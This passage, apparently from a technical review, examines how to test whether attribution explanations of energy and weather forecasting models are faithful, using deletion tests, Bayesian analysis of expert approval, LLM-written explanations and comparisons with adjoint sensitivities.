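Attention weights offer the weakest guarantee of showing what the model does. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many forecasting models, use these weights to set how much information to mix in from each position. After the first layer, though, each position already contains information from others, so a high weight on Tuesday need not mean that Tuesday's load mattered. In the tests by Li and colleagues on MOMENT, attention passed less often than a random ranking on exchange rates and influenza. On three of the four datasets, deleting the lags with the lowest attention changed the forecast more than deleting those with the highest. Attention did much better than random on weather, so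 it can be informative, but it should be tested before anyone accepts it as an explanation.

Additive models guarantee much more, because their forecast is a sum of separate functions, one per input. Switching an input to its reference changes the forecast by exactly the difference that its function shows. However, if two inputs always move together, like the duplicate thermometers, the functions describe this model but may not describe any other. A purely additive model also can't represent a term like the toy forecaster's extra heating on cold holidays.

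Haag and colleagues found that an additive model without interactions explained 61% of the variance in electricity use in their household data, compared with 67% for the best tree ensemble and 54% for linear regression. For many purposes, an exact explanation would be worth explaining six percentage points less of the variance than the ensemble.

The word "additive" can mislead when it describes a model's output. N-BEATS, a neural forecaster, can split its forecast into a trend and a seasonal part that add up exactly to the forecast. A planner can see the forecast's shape from these parts, but still needs an attribution to learn which past values produced the trend.

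Masks fall in between. The forecaster by Zheng and colleagues removes the usual daily pattern from its input, then selects a small share of the remaining pieces and forecasts from those alone. It needs only 14% to 20% of the observations to forecast well. The researchers call this faithful by construction, provided the window's mean and standard deviation and the seasonal pattern stay fixed.

Raising one switched-off hour in a 96-hour window by 960 MW raises the window's mean by 10 MW. The model adds that mean back at the end, so the forecast changes even though the explanation marks the hour as unused. The part of the network that chooses the mask also reads every piece, including those it then switches off, so changing a switched-off piece can alter the selection. Deletion tests that recompute the mean and the mask would show how much these two effects change the forecast.

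### Which test to run

For a deployed forecasting model, a reasonable minimum is to check the explanation software on a hand-written rule, then run block deletion in both directions on the forecasts that matter. The other tests are worth running when someone is choosing between explanation methods or drawing conclusions about the world.

| Test | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Software bugs, wrong references, swapped inputs | Failures that arise only in large networks | Minutes |
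| Deletion and insertion against random orders | Rankings unrelated to the model | Mediocre rankings, and reactions to impossible inputs | One model run per deleted block, for every order |
| Deletion against a fixed order, such as most recent first | Rankings that carry nothing specific to the forecast | Wrong signs and sizes | One more order |
| Deletion in each direction | Wrong signs among the top inputs | Errors further down the ranking | Two model runs per forecast |
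| Feature injection | Failure to recover a planted effect | Interactions, and wrong sizes if the tester reports only a correlation | One retraining |
| Generated data | Methods that fail badly or measure something else | Small differences between methods, because the network differs from the rule | New data and one training run |
| Weight randomisation | Explanations that ignore what the model learned | Wrong scores that still depend on the weights | A few explanations, no training for neural networks |
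| Seed agreement | Explanations peculiar to one training run | Errors that all the copies share | Several training runs |
| Imitation against original forecasts | Imitations that forecast differently | Imitations that reach the same forecast from other inputs | Almost nothing once the imitation exists |

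## Why an explanation that looks right is weak evidence

Many published studies go no further than expert approval, which requires only a chart and an expert, whereas deletion tests and planted effects require access to the forecasting model and some computing time. Approval is evidence that an attribution is faithful, but its strength depends on how often experts would also approve an unfaithful one.

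### The weight of one approval

Let F mean that the attribution is faithful, U that it is unfaithful, and A that an expert finds it plausible. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(U \mid A)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(A \mid U)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which approval multiplies the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a faithful method produces a plausible picture 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so approval raises an engineer's confidence that the method is faithful from 50% to 56%.

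Now suppose an analyst tries four methods and shows the engineer one that looks right. If each method has its own independent chance of looking right, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1-0.1^4}{1-0.3^4} = \frac{0.9999}{0.9919} \approx 1.01$$

Almost any four methods would have produced a presentable picture, so the engineer learns hardly anything from seeing one. The engineer would have learned far more from the pictures the analyst left out.

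| What the engineer sees | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, which looks right | 1.29 | 56% |
| One picture, which looks wrong | 0.33 | 25% |
| One that looks right, chosen from four | 1.01 | 50% |
| All four, and all look right | 2.73 | 73% |
| All four, and only one looks right | 0.05 | 5% |

The rows with four methods assume that the four are either all faithful or all unfaithful, as they might be if they all explained the same poor imitation of the forecaster. If each method independently had a 50% chance of being faithful, a picture drawn at random from the plausible ones would still have a 56% chance of being faithful. An engineer who sees only the chosen picture can't tell which case applies.

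Asking more experts helps less than it seems to. Ten independent approvals would multiply the odds by about 12, but if ten engineers learned from the same textbooks and look at the same chart, their approvals are closer in strength to one independent approval than to ten.

To measure its own approval rates, a utility could show its engineers unlabelled charts, some from an attribution that has passed faithfulness tests and some from a forecaster with scrambled weights, and count how many of each kind they approve.

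### Why unfaithful scores look right

The input data already contain many of the patterns that experts look for in an explanation. Suppose a method scores temperature as w(T − T′), where T′ is the reference temperature and w is a number that should come from the model. Whatever w is, the scores over a day follow the temperature curve or its mirror image. If a bug replaced w with a random number, its sign would still be right about half the time. In those cases, an engineer would see temperature push demand up before dawn and let it fall by the afternoon, as expected on a winter day, even though the daily cycle in the chart came entirely from the temperature data.

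Correlated inputs cause a similar problem. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, forecast the next day's output of a 16.32 kW solar plant in Porto. Their model's most important input was the irradiance in the weather forecast, followed by clear-sky irradiance, the sunlight that would arrive without clouds. Clear-sky irradiance had an average absolute score of 0.55 kW, compared with 0.12 kW for solar elevation, the sun's height above the horizon.

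The researchers then removed clear-sky irradiance and three other largely redundant inputs. The error rose only from 11.79% to 11.85% of the plant's capacity, but solar elevation rose to second place, at 0.76 kW. Clear-sky irradiance and solar elevation both indicate how much sun is possible at a given hour, so a solar engineer would probably approve either ranking, even if the attribution method had credited the wrong input.

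Experts can also explain many patterns after seeing them. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, studied a neural network that forecasts wind power at sites in four US states. The importance of wind direction peaked in July, which they attribute to more organised wind patterns in warm months. It peaked again in December, and they suggest that wind direction may become more predictable in the cold. Either explanation could be right, but an expert could probably have explained a peak in April too.

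They also suggest that some high wind speeds got low scores because turbines were facing the wrong way. But the power figures in this dataset come from a simulation, which probably contains no misaligned turbines.

### Selection without dishonesty

Analysts look for bugs when a chart looks strange but not when it looks sensible. As a result, published charts can make the methods behind them look more reliable than they are, even if nobody cheats.

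In the wind study, the software at first assigned no importance to the site number because it could not compute gradients for integer codes. After Southam and colleagues found and fixed the problem, the site number ranked at the top alongside recent power output. Without the fix, recent power output would presumably have ranked first alone, and few wind engineers would have questioned that ranking.

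The repaired scores may still have a flaw that a chart would not reveal. GradientSHAP, the method the researchers used, multiplies a gradient by the input's distance from reference values. If the repair uses the distance between site numbers, sites at either end of the list will tend to get large scores just because of the numbering. Sites 0 and 10 did get the highest scores, and sites 4, 5 and 6 got lower ones, a pattern the researchers attribute to local conditions. They could check by renumbering the sites and reordering the network's internal table to match. Each site's score should stay the same, because this change would not affect any forecast.

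Analysts can choose which faithfulness test to report, as well as which picture to show. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation ranks higher. Running several tests and reporting only the one the explanation passed is selective reporting, as is trying four explanation methods and showing one.

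### What recent energy studies checked

Three other energy studies from 2025 and 2026 compare attributions with domain knowledge. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) forecasts the next hour's load in Texas, with a focus on extreme weather. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (Bhupatiraju and Ahn, 2025) forecasts load in south central Texas up to a year ahead. SHAPformer, the network Hertel and colleagues built for the 2025 load study, forecasts a week of German load and, in the 2026 version of the paper, electricity prices.

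| Study | Forecaster | Attribution | Expectation it matched | Separate test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abubakkar and colleagues, load in extreme weather | Convolutional network combined with a Transformer | SHAP version for neural networks | Temperature matters most in extreme heat and cold | None; only the stability of the ranking |
| Khan and colleagues, solar | LightGBM, a tree ensemble | TreeSHAP | Forecast irradiance matters most | Partial: shuffled inputs |
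| Southam and colleagues, wind | LSTM with attention | GradientSHAP | More wind gives more power | Appeal to the method's mathematical properties |
| Hertel and colleagues, load and prices | Transformer trained with inputs missing | Exact Shapley values for groups of inputs | Lower load on weekends and holidays, higher load in the cold | Known answers, on generated data only |
| Bhupatiraju and Ahn, load up to a year ahead | XGBoost, a tree ensemble | SHAP | Sudden surges signal peaks | None; only forecast accuracy |

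Khan and colleagues made the most useful checks on a real forecasting model. They shuffled each input in turn and measured how much the error grew, which tests the model's reliance on that input without using Shapley values. Irradiance, clear-sky irradiance and low cloud ranked highest under both shuffling and SHAP. The SHAP rankings also stayed similar when they retrained the model on five different periods. Even so, they conclude that the high score for clear-sky irradiance describes one fitted model, not the plant. Shuffling measures average reliance over a whole year, so the explanation of any single hour remains untested.

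In the extreme-weather study, the researchers had already built their expectation about temperature into the training. The training penalises forecasts that stray too far from a known curve of demand against temperature:

$$L_{\text{parabolic}} = \frac1N\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ |\hat y_i - D(T_i)| - \epsilon(T_i)\bigr)^2$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the forecast, D(T) is the demand on the curve at temperature T, and ε(T) is a tolerance. The curve runs from about 51,000 MW at 0 °C down to 38,000 at 18 °C and up to 85,000 at 40 °C. Together with a limit on hourly jumps, the penalty cut the error on extreme events by 14.7%, so it seems worth having. But temperature scores that follow the curve can't then count as independent confirmation of it.

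Abubakkar and colleagues also give two different accounts of their results. In the abstract, temperature has the most influence in normal conditions, and wind and rain gain influence during cold fronts and heatwaves. In the results, past load ranks first and temperature third in normal conditions, and temperature ranks first in extreme events. Many load engineers would accept either account. The researchers recomputed the ranking with 20 different samples of background data and found close agreement (a rank correlation of 0.91), but this shows only that the ranking is stable, not that it is faithful to the model.

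Hertel and colleagues did test their method, SHAPformer, on generated data. Its importance shares were off by 1.64 percentage points on average, against 5.41 for the best competing method. The comparison somewhat favours SHAPformer, because the competing methods were applied to other networks and, as the researchers acknowledge, models that learned different dependencies may have different valid explanations.

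On the real load data, domain knowledge could not show which explanations were faithful. SHAPformer's scores ranked past load as the most important input. Two other SHAP methods, applied to an ordinary Transformer with almost the same accuracy, emphasized the hour and the day of the week and gave past load much less importance. Hertel and colleagues consider both ways of forecasting reasonable. The two networks may work differently, so all three sets of scores could be faithful. But if one set was wrong, a load engineer could not have told from the chart.

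The south central Texas study has a different problem, because its explanation may be faithful and still hide a broken model. Bhupatiraju and Ahn used SHAP to find out where their model fell short, then added new inputs. The error of XGBoost dropped from 3.21% to 0.79%. One of the most important new inputs was

$$\text{spike} = \frac{\text{load} - \text{mean}_{24}}{\text{mean}_{24} + 1}$$

where mean₂₄ is the average load over the previous 24 hours. They describe it as useful for detecting extreme peaks, which sounds sensible. But the formula uses the current load, the very quantity that the model has to forecast, and mean₂₄ is an input too. With a mean of 8,000 MW and a spike of 0.1, the load must be 8,000 + 0.1 × 8,001, or about 8,800 MW. If the code follows the printed formula, the model can work out the answer from its inputs, and much of the improvement would disappear in real use. An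 expert asked whether surges matter would say yes. The better question is whether anyone would know the spike when issuing the forecast.

Some checks have reassuring names but test very little. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, reports a "fidelity" for its SHAP scores:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}\bigl(f(X),\ \psi_0 + \sum_i \psi_i(X)\bigr)}{\text{Var}(f(X))}$$

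Here $\psi_0$ is the average output, the $\psi_i$ are the scores and MSE is the mean squared difference. The fidelity is 1 whenever the scores add up to the forecast. For the forecaster f = 10·x2, which ignores x1, a method that gave all the credit to x1 would still have a fidelity of 1 on days when both lags are equal.

### How people judge explanations

Pourghasem's (2025) master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, includes a small experiment on whether people recognise a faithful explanation. The experiment used a classifier, not a forecasting model, to identify activities such as walking and sitting from motion-sensor data. Twelve people each judged 12 cases. For each case, they read two texts about the same attribution scores, one from a fixed template and one from a language model. The template reported the scores directly,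 so the language model's text could at best be equally faithful to them.

The nine non-experts nevertheless rated the language model's text as more faithful (p = 0.00003). The three experts saw no difference in faithfulness (p = 1.0), but they too found the language model's text clearer and more helpful. Overall, participants preferred it in 77.8% of responses. Pourghasem suggests that people who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything.

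The p-values are probably too small, because they were calculated as if the 108 ratings from nine people were independent. Three experts are also far too few to show that expertise protects people from mistaking clear writing for faithfulness, and their self-described expertise was in explanation methods, not in the subject. The result for non-experts still shows how people can make this mistake.

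Professional training may not prevent misplaced trust in explanations. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, according to *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Other studies test whether explanations help people understand a forecast, which is easier to show. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) evaluated LIME and SHAP explanations of sales-deal forecasts with human participants, and reports that the explanations "greatly helped lay humans" understand the predictions. But people can also understand an explanation that is wrong. None of these experiments tested whether load engineers or meteorologists can tell faithful attributions of a forecasting model from unfaithful ones, so the 70% in the opening calculation remains a guess.

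### When a language model writes the explanation

Many users prefer sentences to charts, and language models can write as many as they need. Aksu and colleagues had a language model describe a series of yearly figures, the forecast for it and how the two were related. GPT-4, standing in for a human reader, then tried to predict the forecast from the past figures and the text. The smaller its error, the better they rated the explanation.

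The researchers also used the same procedure to write a text about a *random* forecast, a control that many evaluations lack. The table gives the reader's error on tourism data, from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Forecaster | No text | Text about a random forecast | Text about the real forecast | Share of the gain from the random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.455 | 0.341 | 0.291 | 70% |
| PatchTST | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 70% |
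| Moirai | 0.666 | 0.536 | 0.523 | 91% |
| ETS | 0.416 | 0.362 | 0.296 | 45% |
| ARIMA | 0.451 | 0.413 | 0.376 | 51% |

A text about the wrong forecast gave between 45% and 91% of the benefit of the real text. It probably helped because it also described the past figures, and a good description of those makes the next ones easier to guess. An evaluator who compared the real text only with no text would have credited the explanation with the whole gain.

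The real text beat the random one in every comparison, so it carried some information about the forecast. But a text can help a reader predict the forecast without explaining how the model produced it. For example, one text in the study describes a slight increase followed by a levelling off. A reader can predict a flat forecast from this without learning which past values the forecast depended on.

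Aksu and colleagues used a second test to try to get closer to the reasons for a forecast. GPT-4 invented a new series to fit the explanation, and the reader had to predict the forecaster's output for that series. An explanation that only describes a single forecast is less likely to pass this test, although a series built to fit the explanation may well lead to a similar forecast. In a two-part human study, the automatic scores agreed moderately with people's judgements (kappa values of 0.42 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

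Other systems give the language model a list of attribution scores to put into words. The text can then be no more faithful than the scores, and it may be less so. Pourghasem found several ways for it to go wrong:

- With instructions to list the three most influential points, the model listed exactly three even when none mattered.
- It sometimes presented scores close to zero as important. On ten cases with nothing to report, its faithfulness averaged 2.6 out of 5. When the prompt contained only the influential points, or stated that there were none, the average was 5.
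- After learning where the sensors were and what they measured, it wrote more interesting texts, but sometimes mistook the scores for sensor readings and invented movements to go with them.

The invented movements matter most for forecasting. A language model's training text links cold weather to higher demand and Christmas to busy shops, so the model can write a convincing paragraph about temperature even when temperature barely figures in the scores. Pourghasem largely fixed the problem by explicitly telling the model not to infer movements from the scores. A stricter safeguard would be to replace the input names with neutral labels, let the model write its text, and put the names back afterwards. Another useful check is to give the language model scores from a scrambled forecaster. If engineers find the resulting text just as convincing, their approval of the real explanation is weak evidence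 that it is right.

Language models can also explain their own predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these self-explanations help predict model behaviour, but it also reports that highly misleading ones were more common for some inputs that take expertise to explain. The risk ratio was 1.83 for radiation therapy in predictions of breast cancer recurrence and 1.60 for education in predictions of income, but about 1.0 for race, sex and age. If the same pattern holds for forecasting models, explanations may need the most checking for the technical inputs on which people most want an expert-sounding account.

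### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement with domain knowledge is much stronger evidence that an attribution is faithful when an unfaithful one would probably not have agreed. In Hirose's load model, for example, yesterday's heat lowers today's forecast. Suppose an engineer works this out before seeing any attribution scores and writes down that yesterday's temperature should have the opposite sign to today's. Neither a textbook heating and cooling curve nor scores that simply follow the temperature would show that reversal.

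Suppose a faithful attribution would show the reversal 60% of the time and an unfaithful one 5% of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises confidence that the attribution is faithful from 50% to 92%. Even if the analyst tried four methods and showed only one that matched, the ratio would be about 5.3 and the confidence 84%. A faithful method is less likely to match this specific expectation than a vague one, but a match is much stronger evidence.

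A story made up afterwards can be tested this way. If the long Christmas break explains the odd December pattern in the German load study, the pattern should be weaker in a region where factories stay open. Someone could write down this prediction before explaining a forecaster trained on that region's load.

Plausibility and faithfulness sometimes rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared explanations from several language models and found that those with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, though it cautions that the sample was small. Larger models did better on both. Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of attribution methods, however, warned of the opposite pattern. Comparing models this way may help someone choose one, but it doesn't show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

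Plausibility also matters for practical use. One week-ahead forecast in the German load study has 2,184 input values, and nobody in a control room could use a list of 2,184 scores, however faithful. Grouping the inputs into seven past days and six other variables gives an engineer 13 scores for familiar things. The engineer can also check a familiar claim, such as a cold front arriving on Thursday, against the weather forecast. Aksu and colleagues cite a review by Fok and Weld, which concluded that explanations are useful only if they help people verify a prediction. So when several explanations have passed the same faithfulness tests, expert opinion is a good way to choose between them.

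## Comparing learned sensitivities with known physics

For some systems, physicists can use the equations for moving air and water to calculate how strongly a forecast should depend on each earlier value. They can then measure how far a neural network's sensitivities are from the correct ones. Load engineers have little besides experience to compare an attribution with, because nobody has exact equations for electricity demand.

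### What an adjoint model computes

Picture three weather stations in a row, A, B and C, with a steady wind from A towards C. Every hour the wind replaces half the air at B with air from A, and half the air at C with air from B. The temperature at A stays the same. After two hours, the temperature at C is

$$C_2 = 0.25A_0 + 0.5B_0 + 0.25C_0$$

The coefficients are the sensitivities of the forecast. If B is one degree warmer now, the forecast for C two hours from now is half a degree warmer.

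A forecaster could find these numbers by changing one station at a time and rerunning the model, but that takes one run per input. A global weather model with 73 variables on a quarter-degree grid has about 75 million inputs. An adjoint model finds all the sensitivities in one backward run. It starts from the forecast quantity and goes back step by step, passing the sensitivity of each value on to the earlier values that produced it. For the stations (A, B, C) this gives

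$$(0,\ 0,\ 1) \to (0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5) \to (0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.25)$$

so the sensitivity spreads upwind as the calculation goes further back in time.

The general form appears in Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. Suppose a model turns the starting state x₀ into the later state xₜ, and the matrix M holds the derivative of every later value with respect to every starting value. A small change then grows as δxₜ = M δx₀, and the sensitivity of a forecast quantity J is

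$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = M^{T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_t}$$

Meteorologists have long used adjoints to find where extra observations would most improve a forecast. Adjoints are hard to write, and they usually stop being useful after a few days because they assume that small changes grow linearly.

Every neural network comes with an adjoint, because the backpropagation used to train it performs the same backward calculation. Hakim (2026), in *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events*, notes that researchers once had adjoints for only a few traditional models but can now get them easily for AI models. The adjoint gives the plain gradient, which needs no reference input, so a badly chosen reference can't explain a mismatch with known physics. But unlike a physical adjoint, this gradient describes whatever the network has learned rather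 than the physical equations.

Two numbers measure how well they agree. With g for the network's gradient and a for the adjoint's sensitivities, they are

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\langle g, a\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|a\|}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\|g - a\|}{\|a\|}$$

The cosine compares only the pattern of the sensitivities. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones. The relative error also counts differences in size. A gradient of zero everywhere has a relative error of 1, so any gradient with a higher error is further from the truth than zero is. Suppose a network forecasts C by repeating C's present temperature, so that the network's gradient is (0, 0, 1). Its cosine with the true sensitivities is 0.41 and its relative error is 1.53, yet its forecasts would be almost perfect if the three stations always had nearly the same temperature.

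### Four networks that forecast convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, using a system whose right answers they could compute. They simulated a layer of fluid between a hot bottom plate and a cold top plate, in which warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks. They trained four networks of different designs on the same 50 simulated trajectories, with the same loss function and optimiser. Each network predicts the next state from the current one and can run on its own output for 100 steps.

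On 20 new trajectories, all four networks forecast well, and their average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true field even at step 100. The researchers then took the average temperature of a small target region at step 20 and computed its sensitivity to the earlier temperatures and velocities, once with each network's gradient and once with the adjoint of the simulation.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine with the adjoint | Mean relative error |
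|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | close to 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | close to 2 |

The Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were no better than the model with the worst forecasts. In one test case, the adjoint shows a long band of positive temperature sensitivity some way from the target, along the edge of a plume that later drifts into it. The Swin Transformer's gradient has scattered patches of both signs near the target and very little along the plume's path. A rough calculation from the two averages suggests its gradients were also about twice as large as they should have been.

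Gradients describe only tiny changes and can be noisy, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the explanation method had caused the patchy map. They altered the starting state, ran each network again and compared its response with the response its gradient predicted. The two agreed closely for all four networks, so the gradients were faithful explanations and the networks had learned the wrong sensitivities. The linear approximation didn't cause the mismatch either, because the simulation's own response stayed close to the adjoint's prediction except for the largest changes.

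The researchers call a network's agreement with the adjoint "sensitivity fidelity". Despite the name, this differs from faithfulness, and a deletion test could not have revealed the fault.

Training allows such faults because it penalises errors in the forecast state and constrains the derivatives only indirectly. In the training data, a plume's edge moves with the surrounding fluid, so a network can probably infer the plume's arrival from many parts of the pattern. Relying on the wrong part adds little forecast error until that part changes independently of the rest.

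Forecasters make such changes deliberately, starting many runs from slightly different states to estimate how uncertain a forecast is. When Chen and colleagues did this, the Swin Transformer's responses were the least accurate of the four. A user who had chosen it for its forecasts would have got misleading estimates of uncertainty.

The network that forecast best also had the best sensitivities, but four networks are too few to estimate how closely the two are usually related. The researchers suggest that some designs preserve local pathways better than others, although they note that the networks also differed in size and how their training went.

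### A right answer for each kind of score

An adjoint is the right standard for a gradient but not for a SHAP score, which measures something else. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore built a separate physical standard for each family of methods. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with only three variables:

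$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Its path through the space of x, y and z has two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. The state circles in one lobe for a while, then crosses to the other. A small network learned to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

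Because the equations are known, the researchers could put the exact derivatives into each method's formula in place of the network's.

| Family | Methods | Physical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | The derivative from the equations |
| Weighted by the input | Input times gradient; layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network | That derivative times the input's value |
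| Measured from a reference input | Integrated gradients; Shapley values | That derivative averaged along the path from the reference, times the distance |

Each family got the sign right in 90% to 100% of cases when judged against its own standard, and in 65% to 76% when judged against a mismatched one, where chance would give about 50%. The sizes of the scores separated the families more clearly than the signs did. Their correlation with the matched standard was 0.86 to 0.99, excluding one variant of relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. Their correlation with a mismatched standard was 0.19 to 0.33.

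An expert who compares SHAP scores with the true sensitivities may find poor agreement even if the network has learned the physics well. The signed scores of the first two families were almost uncorrelated, although they came from the same network, probably because x and y are negative in one lobe, where multiplying by the input reverses the sign. The expert has to translate an expectation such as "more moisture strengthens the storm" before comparing it with an attribution, as with the temperature score on the toy forecaster's cold holiday.

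### Why good forecasts can hide wrong sensitivities

Forecasting is easy in the two lobes but hard in the corridor between them, where a tiny change decides which lobe comes next. Higgs and colleagues found that the network's sensitivities tended to be more accurate in this unstable corridor, even though its forecasts tended to be worse. They measured how unevenly small changes grow at each point, because uneven growth is a sign of the corridor. As unevenness increased, the explanations from six of the seven methods came closer to their physical standard (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 between unevenness and mismatch). Forecast errors also increased, though the relationship was weaker (0.23).

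In a stable region, a network can forecast accurately even when its sensitivities are wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the true outcome is 50 + 0.1a, but the network has learned 50 + 0.1b, so its forecast depends on the wrong input. If a and b both stay between −1 and 1, the forecast is off by at most 0.2, less than half a percent, yet the cosine between the true and learned sensitivities is 0. In an unstable region, where the true outcome is 50 + 5a, learning 50 + 5b instead could cause an error of 10, and training would soon correct it.

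Where small changes die out, many different sets of sensitivities give nearly the same forecast, so training does little to select the right one. Something similar presumably happens with electricity demand. Temperature hardly affects demand on mild days, so accurate forecasts for those days can't show that a model has learned how people heat their homes.

Part of the Lorenz result may come from using the cosine as the measure. If a network's derivatives were off by the same absolute amount everywhere, the cosine would be worst where the true derivatives are smallest. Those errors matter little for forecasting the next time step, but they matter to a scientist who reads the gradient as a description of the mechanism.

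Corridors like this one also complicate tests that require similar explanations for similar inputs. The true sensitivities change abruptly near a tipping point, so a correct explanation would fail such a test. Higgs and colleagues describe their three-variable system as a best case, and nobody has yet tested whether operational forecasting models show the same gap between forecast skill and agreement with known physics.

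### Eleven El Niño events without an adjoint

Most real systems have no exact reference. Chen and colleagues moved from convection to El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. They examined CTEFNet, a network that forecasts sea temperature in the Niño 3.4 region of the central equatorial Pacific. It receives 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts the next 24 months, with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. It learned from simulations by 18 climate models.

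The researchers averaged the model's gradients over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. They had no adjoint to compare the gradients with, so they collected three kinds of indirect evidence.

The researchers kept only grid points where the average sensitivity differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. They also checked that the pattern survived when they left out any one event, including the very strong ones of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16, which rules out a pattern that comes from a single unusual event. But all 11 sets of gradients come from one network, so if it had learned a wrong dependence, that dependence would appear in all 11 as consistently as a correct one. The maps also have 21,600 grid points, including land. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, several hundred ocean points would pass by chance on a map with no signal, and because neighbouring points vary together, they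 would form patches that look meaningful.

When the researchers changed sea temperature and wind in three regions by realistic amounts, the network's forecast changed as the gradient predicted. This is good evidence that the gradient is faithful to the network, but not that the network's physics is right, because all four convection networks passed the same kind of check, including the two with a cosine of only 0.3.

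The network's sensitivities match known mechanisms. About nine months ahead, a warmer eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds raise the forecast. This agrees with the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water weakens the trade winds and the weaker winds let more warm water spread east. However, a network that had learned only that warm water tends to stay warm would show the same sensitivity to temperature. A colder tropical North Atlantic also raises the forecast, as earlier research on links between the oceans would suggest. This is more informative because persistence in the Pacific could not produce it. The network could still have learned only a correlation, since the gradient would look the same if a third factor cooled the Atlantic and warmed the Pacific.

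Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement shows consistency with established dynamics but does not directly validate the sensitivities. Their reading of the twelve monthly maps as a sequence of precursors is also problematic, because the gradient for the month nine months back holds the eight later months fixed, whereas in the ocean a change in that month would alter all of them. An adjoint lets the later states respond. If the latest state were completely known, earlier months would add nothing to the forecast, so a perfect network could have zero sensitivity to a real precursor. Weak sensitivity ten to twelve months ahead may therefore mean only that later months already contain the information.

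A gradient describes how warming changes the index, and warming the eastern Pacific should raise the index during both El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Yet for La Niña the researchers report roughly the same patterns as for El Niño, with the signs reversed. This could easily escape scrutiny because a reversal seems plausible for an opposite event. The reversal makes sense if the La Niña calculation used the negative of the index, and so measured what would strengthen La Niña. A reader has to know whether it did before counting the reversal as support.

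### Cyclone Xynthia

Weather researchers can sometimes compare an AI model's sensitivities with those from the adjoint of a different model. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. An earlier study had used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based weather model, to find what drove the storm's winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The new study used backpropagation to compute the same sensitivities for SFNO, an AI weather model.

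Both methods showed sensitivity to a narrow filament of moisture inside an atmospheric river, a long band of humid air running from near the Azores towards Portugal. Any reasonable model would probably be sensitive to moisture there, so the finer details are stronger evidence. In both sets of maps, drier air on either side of the filament strengthened the storm, and the wind sensitivities had the same S-shaped structure off the Portuguese coast. As the researchers moved the starting time back, SFNO's sensitivities shifted upwind, as they did for the three weather stations.

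There were also mismatches:

- SFNO's forecast depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this.
- After comparable changes to the starting state, surface pressure responded less than in the physics-based model.
- SFNO relied heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of surfaces of equal pressure. COAMPS does not have geopotential as a separate variable but derives it from others.

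The last mismatch may be partly a matter of bookkeeping. In the atmosphere, warming a layer of air thickens it and raises the pressure surfaces above. A gradient with respect to temperature alone holds those surfaces fixed, which is an off-manifold change, and the influence of the warming can end up in the score for geopotential. With Φ for geopotential, a fairer comparison would add the two effects:

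$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial T} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \Phi}\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial T}$$

Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison "purely qualitative" because the two models start from different data and have different variables, grids and definitions of wind energy. The storm was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a summary from the lead author's research centre, CW3E, reports the agreement but none of the mismatches, so it gives too favourable a picture.

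### Exact gradients with unphysical patterns

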